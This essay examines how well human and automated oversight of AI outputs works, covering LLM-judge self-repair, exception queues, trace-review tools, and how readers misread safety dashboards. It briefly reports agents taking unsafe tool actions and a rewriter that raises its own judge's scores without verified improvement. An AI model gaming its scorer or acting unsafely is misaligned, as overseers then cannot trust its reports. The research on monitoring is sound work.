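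Comparing self-repair with plain retries is the fairest test of the feedback itself, because both use the same model. In that comparison, feedback raised the pass rate by 11 percentage points. The much larger gain with the dedicated model came from both the feedback and the change of model, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Self-repair failed to fix 169 outputs and made 21 of them worse, or about 5 percent of everything it tried to repair. A system can limit this damage by keeping the original and sending the reviewer both versions. Another 112 failed because they scored low on transparency, accountability or inclusivity. Verma and colleagues attribute these low scores to limits of current language models that rewriting can't remove.

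The size of the review queue also depends on how the system combines the scores on those three dimensions. In the first round of scoring, 93 percent of outputs failed on transparency but only 10 percent failed overall, so at least 83 percent passed overall despite failing on transparency. If the system had used the worst score instead of the overall one, it would have sent at least 93 percent of outputs for repair, and hardly any would have counted as exceptions.

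### Who judged the repairs

The main weakness of the experiment is that the same scorer guided the rewrite and decided whether it passed. Revising an output to address the scorer's criticisms improves it if they are right, but if they are wrong, it may make the output worse while raising its score, as would happen with the rewrite in the broken-zip case.

No human reviewer checked whether the 426 rewrites were better, so the pass rates show only that the system can raise its own scores. Verma and colleagues list relying on model-based evaluation as a limitation and call for a study comparing their scores with expert judgement. They also work for Responsible AI Labs, the company that makes the tool.

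Two findings are reasons to want an outside check. RAIL Guard's quick and thorough scoring modes had a correlation of only 0.456, so one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.456² ≈ 0.21). Many outputs also scored close to the threshold. The average score was 7.45 in the first round and 7.24 for the dedicated model's rewrites, so a slightly stricter judge could have failed many of the outputs that passed.

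Verma and colleagues also propose using the system's confidence to decide which outputs need attention. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest confidence, 26.2 percent failed, meaning that RAIL Guard gave them a low score, compared with 0.56 percent in the highest quarter. The figures show that low scores tend to come with low confidence, but not that people would find more real errors among the low-confidence outputs.

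The same paper includes an experiment with a more independent answer key. Three human annotators agreed on labels for 400 scenarios in which an agent could use tools, for example to move money or change files. Without a guardrail, agents took unsafe actions in 10.6 percent of runs. When the system checked each proposed action and gave the agent a chance to revise its plan, the rate fell to 7.1 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The improvement is real, but two thirds of the unsafe actions remained. The task was different, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 96.9 percent pass rate, but it is a reason not to read that rate as the share of real problems solved.

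### The review queue

People who review only the exceptions can't correct errors that never reach the queue. If a system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are bad, an LLM judge that catches 90 percent of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones will miss 10 bad outputs and flag 90 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
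| Good outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The reviewer has 180 outputs to read instead of 1,000, and half the flags are wrong. Ten bad outputs go out without anyone seeing them, however careful the reviewer is.

The final number of errors also depends on the reviewer. A person who catches 80 percent of the bad outputs they read will catch 72 of the 90 in the queue. Reading all 1,000 outputs just as carefully would catch 80, which is eight more, but the queue cuts the reading by 82 percent. Few people could read all 1,000 that carefully, though. If fatigue lowered their catch rate to 60 percent, they would catch only 60 by reading everything, 12 fewer than by reading only the queue.

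As the AI system improves, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. With ten bad outputs in 1,000, the same judge would catch nine and wrongly flag 99 good ones, so about 92 percent of the queue would be false alarms.

Automatic repair shortens the queue further. If the shop sent all 180 flagged outputs to a rewriter that got 96.9 percent of them past the judge, a person would review about six. But half of the flagged outputs were good to begin with, so about 90 customers might get a less useful answer. The ten bad outputs that the judge missed would still go out unchanged.

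The usual safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the outputs the judge passed. Here, reviewers who read 82 of the 820 unflagged outputs would find one bad output on average, and would have about a 35 percent chance of finding none. A small sample can show that a judge misses many bad outputs, but finding none in one sample is weak evidence that the judge catches them all.

### Combining human and machine judgements

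Exception review works best if people can correct a machine's mistakes and the system can identify which cases to send them. In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues tested both conditions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions in eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task, or whether an agent's record showed suspicious behaviour. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning, fairness or which of two replies a user had preferred.

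For each question, three people answered without help, and the researchers took their most common answer. This group answer was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two often failed on different questions. People alone were right on 12.7 percent of questions and Sonnet alone on 15.5 percent. If the system always knew whom to trust, its accuracy would be:

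65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Both failed on the remaining 22 percent. The possible gain may be smaller in everyday use, because the team deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes.

The researchers then tried to achieve that gain by choosing between the human and machine answers. One rule, a form of exception review, used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. This approach is related to earlier work by Jain and colleagues on routing by confidence. Another rule used whichever answer was given with more confidence. The researchers measured a model's confidence in several ways, including asking it the same question five times and counting how often the answers agreed.

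Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Some rules helped a little. For example, choosing the more confident answer raised Sonnet's accuracy on the 3,163 test questions from 67.0 to 67.9 percent, but perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1 percent.

With Google's Gemini 3 Flash and confidence based on repeated answers, the threshold rule used the human answer on only 54 of the 3,163 questions and captured 15 of the 418 corrections people could have made. A threshold that used the human answer more often would capture more corrections, but it would also replace more correct machine answers with wrong human ones.

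Confident mistakes were especially common in the safety-related datasets. On unsafe household-robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right, so the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer. Across the three datasets on deception, sabotage and unsafe tasks, this rule and two versions of a router that read the question's content jointly missed about 59 percent of the available human corrections, compared with only 3 or 4 percent on the other five datasets. A queue built from low-confidence cases would therefore have left out many mistakes that people could have corrected.

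Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping the human reviewers. One showed them up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones and fill in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 percent with Sonnet's list and 64.5 percent with Gemini's smaller questions. But reviewers did worse on questions that the model helping them got wrong. Their share of correct answers on those questions fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with Sonnet's help and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with Gemini's.

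An exception queue exists to catch cases where the machine may be wrong, but reviewers who see the machine's suggested answers may correct fewer of its mistakes. The evidence is not conclusive, because the team ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and could not establish that it had assigned people to them at random. The reviewers were also online workers rather than specialists, and might have relied on the suggestions more than experts would.

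Organisations can also choose exceptions by how much harm a mistake could do, regardless of the machine's confidence. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. The shop could send every refund above 500 euros to a person. A reviewer would then see the judge's confident mistakes about large refunds, but mistakes about smaller refunds would still go out unread.

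## The case that scores and suggested fixes weaken human checking

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw a model's suggested answers got fewer questions right when the model was wrong. Because of results like this, some researchers argue that reviewers should be given evidence to work through instead of a ready-made conclusion. Other critics, more worried about the organisation than the reviewer, argue that a dashboard can make an AI system look supervised while changing little about how it behaves or who is accountable for it.

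### Evidence instead of verdicts

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always says which answer is right, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you plan to do and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Miller argues that AI decision tools nevertheless tend to work like Bluster.

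He objects that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Adding an explanation doesn't solve this, because it usually presents the case for the machine's choice and against everything else. A person who disagrees gets no help in testing their own idea. In his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the tool may narrow the options, but the person chooses which to explore and sees evidence on both sides. In his skin cancer example, the tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it.

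In the shop's refund case, such a screen would leave out the score of 4 and the proposed rewrite. It would show the reviewer that the customer bought the jacket 40 days ago, which counts against a refund, and that the zip broke, which counts in favour of one. But the system would still influence what the reviewer reads, so this works only if the evidence it gathers includes the broken zip.

Two experiments suggest that written explanations can draw people away from the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from science articles, about 30 percent of which were wrong. Participants received the full article, the three most relevant passages or an explanation written by a language model. Those with the passages worked faster than those with the full article and were about as accurate. The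 explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so an LLM judge told to look for faults might do less harm.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, along with documents they could open. Participants found the documents the most useful source whether the verdict was right or wrong, but they used them less when the screen also showed a written explanation.

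In the first three trial sessions, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the team instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and allowed five minutes per claim. Three sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that reviewers may read less when a dashboard gives them an "accept this verdict?" button than when they have to answer "what do we owe this customer?"

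### How HANSEL finds and restores the evidence

An agent's trace contains plenty of evidence, but most people won't read all of it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs by agents that carry out tasks on websites. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps, about 25 percent, were needed to check how the agent reached its answer. The rest included homepage loads, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Links to the agent's sources are shorter than the full trace, but they often open without the filters or search terms the agent used.

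HANSEL, the team's tool, is for checking an agent after it has finished, unlike systems such as Magentic-UI that let people steer one while it works. It prepares the evidence as follows:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard list of steps. Each entry contains what the agent observed, its stated reasoning, its action and the web address. Consecutive steps at the same address count as one page.
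2. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the task, the agent's answer and this list. It picks the pages that the agent relied on and the details that matter on each, such as a price or a filter. Its instructions are to leave out abandoned plans, blocked pages and redirects.
3. HANSEL opens the chosen pages in a live browser and replays the agent's clicks, typing and scrolling. Each page then appears with the same filters and scroll position that the agent had, and with the important details highlighted in red.

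The reviewer can use the restored pages like any others. In the team's example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent correctly filters for students and sorts by price but searches in Highland Park instead. The reviewer can change the location on the restored page and see the right answer without setting the filters again. HANSEL doesn't suggest a replacement answer, so the reviewer has to find one.

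When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent answered from "domain knowledge" instead of a page it had visited. Zhang and colleagues point out that a display with no evidence pages would make this obvious.

To test the selection of pages, the team compared it with their own labels:

precision = evidence pages selected / all pages selected = 80.2%

recall = evidence pages selected / all evidence pages = 86.3%

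Of the 497 pages in the traces, HANSEL selected 227, and the researchers had labelled 211 as evidence. The percentages therefore imply that about 182 selections were right, 45 were unnecessary and 29 evidence pages were missing. Unnecessary pages waste a little time, but missing pages are more serious because a reviewer who looks only at the selection may not realise anything is missing. Even with perfect recall, the selection would include only pages the agent visited, so it would omit any rule the agent never looked up.

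### What the HANSEL study found

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat interface that linked to the agent's sources. Both interfaces included the full trace. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per task to submit the answer they believed was correct.

| | HANSEL | Ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on correctly completed tasks | 130.4 seconds | 167.7 seconds |
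| Correct final answers | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was right | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The times in the table cover only the 88 of 112 attempts that ended in a correct answer. Otherwise, people who quickly accepted a wrong answer could make an interface look efficient. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the team estimated a saving of about 43 seconds on these attempts and 45 seconds on all 112.

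The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The percentages represent 46 and 42 correct answers out of 56 attempts per interface, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in about a third of cases, yet they were considerably more confident overall. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of over-trust and suggest prompting people to inspect particular evidence before accepting an answer.

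A researcher watched every session and participants knew they had to submit correct answers, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at home. Both interfaces showed the agent's answer, and neither included a score or a suggested fix. The study is good evidence that restored pages speed up checking, but it can't show whether hiding a verdict would improve decisions.

### The cost of reading evidence

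One reply to Miller is that people may not have the time or inclination to use the evidence. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Some had no help, some saw the AI's estimate, and others saw evidence for and against, with or without the estimate. In a setup modelled on Miller's proposal, another group could click buttons to open the evidence on each side.

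Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with buttons had the worst average error score, 0.230, while those who saw only the AI's estimate scored 0.173. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25. Participants given evidence took 52 to 57 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 seconds for those with only the AI's estimate or no help. Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons opened both sides every time.

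Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found the opposite. In their experiments, evidence for and against each option led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than recommendations did, although people were slightly more likely to reject good advice. Kornowicz notes that the other team showed some evidence by default and used a task with six features instead of 20. Either difference could matter, since evidence that people have to open often goes unread. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. (Jain and colleagues have also compared evidence with verdicts, in fact-checking.)

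HANSEL saved its users time, while the evidence in Kornowicz's study slowed participants down. These results are compatible because many of HANSEL's users would otherwise have repeated the agent's search by hand, whereas Kornowicz's participants could just make an estimate. An evidence view is therefore likely to help someone who already intends to check and to slow down someone who would otherwise glance at a score. If it added ten seconds to each of the shop's 5,000 daily replies, the staff would spend about 14 more hours a day in total.

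Miller accepts much of this. He expects evaluative AI to require more mental effort, concedes that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and says recommendations may suit decisions made at scale. He intends his approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore the options.

Reviewers also need expertise to use evidence, since a list of a lesion's features is of little use to someone who doesn't know how much each one matters. But expertise offers limited protection against a persuasive display. *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites work by Li and colleagues in which even experts over-trusted wrong outputs that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

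### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Better evidence won't help if the reviewer has no real power, or if the organisation shouldn't be using the system at all. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

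He argues first that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people often follow bad advice and override good advice. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

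Green is little more hopeful about "meaningful" oversight, because explanations can increase trust in wrong advice and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Agencies also rely on their staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes, even though they adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do.

Green therefore reaches his second conclusion, that oversight policies can do harm by making flawed systems easier to adopt. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, and there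 is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

The policies can also shift blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had put the system into use. An assessment dashboard could make it easier to blame reviewers in the same way, since its log may record who pressed "accept" but not which manager allowed 15 seconds per case.

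*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need, which is a harder standard to meet than showing that a person is involved in the process.

Green's own remedy goes further by requiring an agency to justify an algorithm's use in writing, and to provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it, before adopting it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. If officials distrust an algorithm enough to expect frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

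Most of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Checking a refund reply may be easier, because the reviewer can look up the policy. Green also cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so human checking doesn't always fail. He accepts that better design could help, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the advice. But he argues that even excellent reviewers can't justify a use that violates people's rights, and that their presence might make such a use harder to oppose.

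### What evaluations of responsible-AI tools measured

Green wants evidence that oversight works before a system goes into use. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found little such evidence for tools meant to make AI development more responsible. It analysed 37 publications about 27 tools, including ten software toolkits, six documentation templates or similar aids to transparency, and five workshop guides.

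Most of the evaluations measured usability, or how easily the intended users can work with a tool. They typically relied on interviews, workshops or sessions in which a few participants thought aloud. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, or whether using the tool causes the desired change. Two of those examined the early effects of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops.

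A tool can do well on usability and still change nothing. Berman and colleagues give the example of someone who easily checks a model's fairness during a study but can't get their team to act on the result at work. Most of the evaluations would miss this because they observed individuals, not teams. Ease of use can even conflict with a tool's purpose. A tool meant to make developers stop and question a decision may fail if it fits smoothly into their routine.

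The team searched for tools in late 2022 and chose them for variety, so the counts don't describe every tool, and newer ones may have better evidence. A lack of effectiveness studies doesn't show that the tools are ineffective, but a company can't cite a successful usability study as proof that its dashboard makes its AI safer.

### What outside overseers said

Companies also publish assessments for people outside, in documents such as Google's Model Cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which describe a system's performance, uses and limitations. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people from government, law and civil society about their value for outside oversight. Each participant chose a type of document and examined a completed example. The researchers grouped their concerns into four barriers:

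- **The public comes second.** The documents concentrate on technical details and say too little about how a system's uses could harm people. Of a face recognition model's accuracy figures, one researcher remarked, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better."
- **Companies choose what to show.** They have reasons to publish documents about their most presentable models and to withhold them for the controversial or unfinished ones that most need scrutiny. Participants said that fear of legal liability adds to this, because admitting to a known risk could be used against the company.
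- **Disclosure replaces action.** Transparency is the demand that annoys the fewest people, according to one participant, but it is often unclear what anyone does with the information. Another was troubled that a company listed major limitations of its sentiment analysis product and sold it anyway.
- **Responsibility moves to the user.** Some participants read the Transparency Notes as telling customers to make good choices, when they wanted Microsoft to explain its own.

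One attorney also suspected that companies use the documents to prevent stronger regulation. These are opinions about companies' motives, not measurements of the documents' effects. Of the 19 participants, 16 were based in the US. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the sample may have been friendlier to the industry than the field as a whole. That makes the participants' criticism more striking.

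The participants still considered such documents valuable, but wanted them to include information about unfinished models and about who made the important decisions and why. Kawakami and colleagues warn against reading the study as a call to remove the documents.

The same reply applies to dashboards. Green himself wants agencies to track when staff override an algorithm so that they can look for racial disparities, which requires records. If a reviewer accepted 300 flagged replies in four seconds each, an auditor can at least discover from the shop's log that the review was a formality.

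Whether a poor dashboard is better than none depends on what the organisation would do without it. If the shop would use its refund model anyway, even a sparse record gives someone a chance to find the mistakes later. But if managers approve the model only because a person will review each reply, and that person catches very little, the dashboard has helped put a faulty system into use.

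## Do readers understand the scores?

An auditor reviewing a dashboard's records has to understand the scores in them, but few researchers have tested whether people do. In the most closely related studies, people were better at reading what a display showed than at recognising what it left out.

### The Systemic Risk Index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard meant to make AI safety scores readable for people outside the field, such as journalists and policy analysts. The index scores 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

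The items cover four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of a model. Each cell shows a score out of 100, where higher means safer, and a letter grade from F- to A+. Readers can compare companies or single models, switch between average and worst-case scores, and use a slider to set how much a model's capability counts. They can also open each risk to see its benchmarks, each with a short description and a link to the source.

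The team doesn't show harmful model answers on the public screen, so readers can trace a score to a benchmark but can't use the screen to check whether an answer deserved its score. The dashboard also doesn't suggest fixes. Research on it therefore tests only how people read assessment results.

The letter grades may mislead some readers. The published scores and grades fit fifteen equal bands, each about 6.7 points wide, so a 59.6 earns a C+. In many American schools, 59 percent is a failing grade. The bands also make tiny differences look meaningful. Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 earns a B+, while its cyber score of 73.3 earns a B, and the cells show no margin of error.

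### Average and worst-case scores

The index tests each item in several versions. Some reword the question or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Another places the request in a realistic job, with invented documents and some pressure to complete the task. The original wording doesn't count towards the score, because a model may have seen the public benchmark during training.

Suppose a model scores 90, 85 and 20 on three versions of one item. The average is 65, which doesn't show that one version scored only 20. Someone who wants to know how the model usually behaves needs the average, but someone worried about attackers should look at the worst score, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works.

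The dashboard's worst-case score is not the lowest score a model received, however. The software finds the lowest score for each item and then averages those. In this invented example, the model also answers a second item:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 90 | 85 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| Item B | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Both items | | | | 72.5 | 45 |

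A reader who sees a worst-case score of 45 could reasonably assume that no answer scored below 45, but one scored 20.

Every model scored lower under the worst-case rule than on average, by 14.8 to 36.6 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell the least, from 87.9 to 73.1, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B fell the most, from 72.4 to 35.8. Google's Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average as the Llama model but a worst-case score of 50.3. A reader who compared only their averages would miss the gap of more than 14 points between their worst-case scores.

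Yet no model moves more than two places in the ranking. The choice of rule therefore matters less for comparing models' safety than for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

Some of the drop also comes from arithmetic. The lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average, and adding versions can't raise the lowest score. The worst-case rule also picks up scoring mistakes. If a judge wrongly gave a low score to one answer in 20, independently each time, about 23 percent of items with five versions would contain at least one such mistake (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23).

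The team's checks on its scoring were fairly reassuring. Its two LLM judges agreed with human raters almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 and 0.79 for the judges and 0.82 for the humans. The check on the rewritten questions was less reassuring. A human rater decided that 83 percent of 96 sampled rewrites still tested the original harm, but only four of the eight paraphrases about manipulation did, so some of the lowest scores may come from questions whose meaning had changed.

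### The capability slider

The slider combines a model's safety score with a measure of its general ability:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's capability on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *w* is the position of the slider, from 0 to 1. If *s* is 80 and *c* is 60, the same answers from the model get a score of 80 when *w* is 0, about 57 (the square root of 80 × 40) when *w* is 0.5, and 40 when *w* is 1.

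The idea behind the slider is that risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how it behaves. But the formula can mark down a capable model even if it behaved perfectly. With a safety score of 100 and a capability of 60, a model would get only 63 at the halfway point. The slider can also reverse a comparison, as it does for these two invented models:

| Slider position (w) | Capable model (s = 80, c = 60) | Weak model (s = 50, c = 10) |
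|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 67 |
| 1 | 40 | 90 |

The weak model overtakes the capable one when *w* is about 0.37. When *w* is 1, the safety tests don't count. Readers who move the slider may work this out, but those who see only a screenshot taken at the halfway point could easily conclude that the weak model behaved better in the tests.

### What 21 users reported

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. In the table, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as agreement.

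| Statement, in short | Agreed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| It is clear whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the average or the worst case | 17 |
| I understand how changing the capability weight affects the ranking | 16 |
| I can easily find a score's source, method and limitations | 15 |
| I understand how that choice can change a company's ranking | 14 |
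| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one overall score can't show a company is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

("That choice" is the choice between average and worst case.)

Almost everyone felt they understood the score, but fewer than half felt they understood its limits. The team points out that participants reported their own understanding, which the study did not measure. It also recruited people who were easy to reach, so the participants may not resemble the journalists and policy analysts the dashboard is for. Even in a random sample of 21, a result of 10 would be compatible with a share of about 28 to 68 percent in the wider population.

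People can also sincerely say they understand something they have misread or never looked at. One row shows results from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons. Correct answers are a bad sign because they mean the model has dangerous knowledge. According to the row's description, "a high score is the worrying one." But all nine companies score below 10 and receive an F or F-. The dashboard seems to have reversed the numbers already, which would make a high score reassuring. A participant who never opened the row could truthfully agree that the direction of the scores was clear.

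The row is also labelled "diagnostic", which means it doesn't count towards the grade. Anthropic's score of 85.7 for weapons risks is the average of the other two benchmarks in that group, 94.4 and 77.0. A reader who missed the label and averaged all three rows would get 59.8.

### What a comprehension test would ask

A real test needs questions with right and wrong answers. For this dashboard, it could include the following:

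| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A model's worst-case score is 45. Did all its answers score at least 45? | No. The score averages the lowest result for each item. |
| A model's score drops from 80 to 57 when you move the slider. Did it give more harmful answers? | No. Only the weight on capability changed. |
| A company has a B+ overall. Does its newest model have a B+? | Cannot tell. The company's grade combines several models. |
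| A company scores 75.4 for loss of control. Could people shut its models down in an emergency? | Cannot tell. The score comes from one benchmark, which asks models to choose between answers about power, resources and survival. |

The "cannot tell" questions matter most, because they cover the limits that only ten of the 21 participants said they understood. Researchers should also ask how confident people are in each answer, because someone who is confidently wrong has less reason to look something up than someone who knows they are unsure.

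### How data scientists misread charts

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent misreading. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied charts that explain a model's predictions, similar to those in Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people had high incomes and built six common problems into the exercise. For one problem, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a suspicious spike in the predictions at that age.

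Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. One participant saw that being 38 had the strongest positive effect and decided that this made sense, despite not knowing why. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7.

The team then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial, and asked what the charts' axes represented. One axis always showed a score for how much a factor contributed to the model's predictions. Only 5.6 percent described it accurately for charts about a single prediction, and 1.9 percent for each of the two other kinds of chart. Roughly half didn't understand it at all, and many of them thought it showed the prediction itself.

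Some of the 197 participants saw charts whose labels the researchers had rearranged to make the least important factors look like the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about as ready for use.

Other results from the survey are more encouraging. People read one tool's charts more accurately than the other's, so design may make a difference. Those who felt surer of their understanding also tended to read the charts more accurately (correlation 0.49). Self-reports like those of the 21 dashboard users are therefore some evidence of understanding, although confidence accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

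People may also act on results that they find hard to read. In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), 20 machine learning practitioners made decisions in a simulated scenario using toolkits that measure whether a model treats groups fairly. The toolkits strongly influenced their decisions, even though the presentation of the results needed much improvement. But the study used surveys and interviews, which are better at revealing complaints about a display than at measuring how often people misread it.

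### Conclusions that a display does not support

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well people understand explanations of a model's predictions. The Systemic Risk Index still lacks this kind of test. The researchers showed 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four types of explanation for models that predicted the risk of disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them.

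One explanation was a bar chart of how important each factor was to the model overall. Participants had to judge whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the chart didn't show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk.

The participants did much better on statements that the explanations could settle. On these, 85 percent were right with a map of how the prediction changed as two factors varied, and 68 percent were right with the bar chart. The figure was 53 percent for counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the prediction, and 50 percent for a full description of the model. When the correct answer was "cannot infer", people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39 percent were right. Significantly fewer recognised the limits of the map and the bar chart, although they had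 read these displays best.

With the bar chart and the full description, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. If the same is true of safety scores, some of the ten people who said they knew the index's limits may have been wrong.

The test may exaggerate the problem, since people expect a test question to have a definite answer and may be reluctant to choose "cannot infer". But a policy analyst with a report to finish may be just as reluctant to conclude that nothing can be inferred.

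More information doesn't necessarily help people understand a score. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When a chart lacked the information participants wanted, they often made assumptions about how it worked and answered anyway. They then got a dashboard with more charts and a chatbot that chose relevant explanations, but neither reliably corrected their mistakes. Rows that expand to show more detail, like those in the Systemic Risk Index, could have the same weakness.

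A different chatbot worked better by pointing out what the current chart could not show, explaining why the user's conclusion didn't follow, and then offering a chart that answered the question. In a study of 316 people, this approach significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. A note beside the index's loss-of-control score might therefore help more than another link. It could read, "This tests which answers a model chooses, not whether people can shut it down."

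Agent traces are even harder for readers to understand. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about which parts of an AI's written reasoning depended on which others. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. Participants with a technical background did no better. The study didn't test scores, but it gives reason to doubt that showing a model's reasoning will clarify a confusing score.

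### Uncertainty and report cards

Some scores are easy to misread because they sound like something familiar. The research organisation METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a "time horizon" of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The figure can be mistaken for the time the model can work alone, but the model usually finishes these tasks much faster than people do.

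The estimate is also much less precise than it looks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR published this interval with the estimate, but one of the measure's creators wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate its precision. This is an insider's impression rather than a survey finding, but it concerns one of the best-known AI scores. Publishing the uncertainty clearly doesn't guarantee that readers will take it into account.

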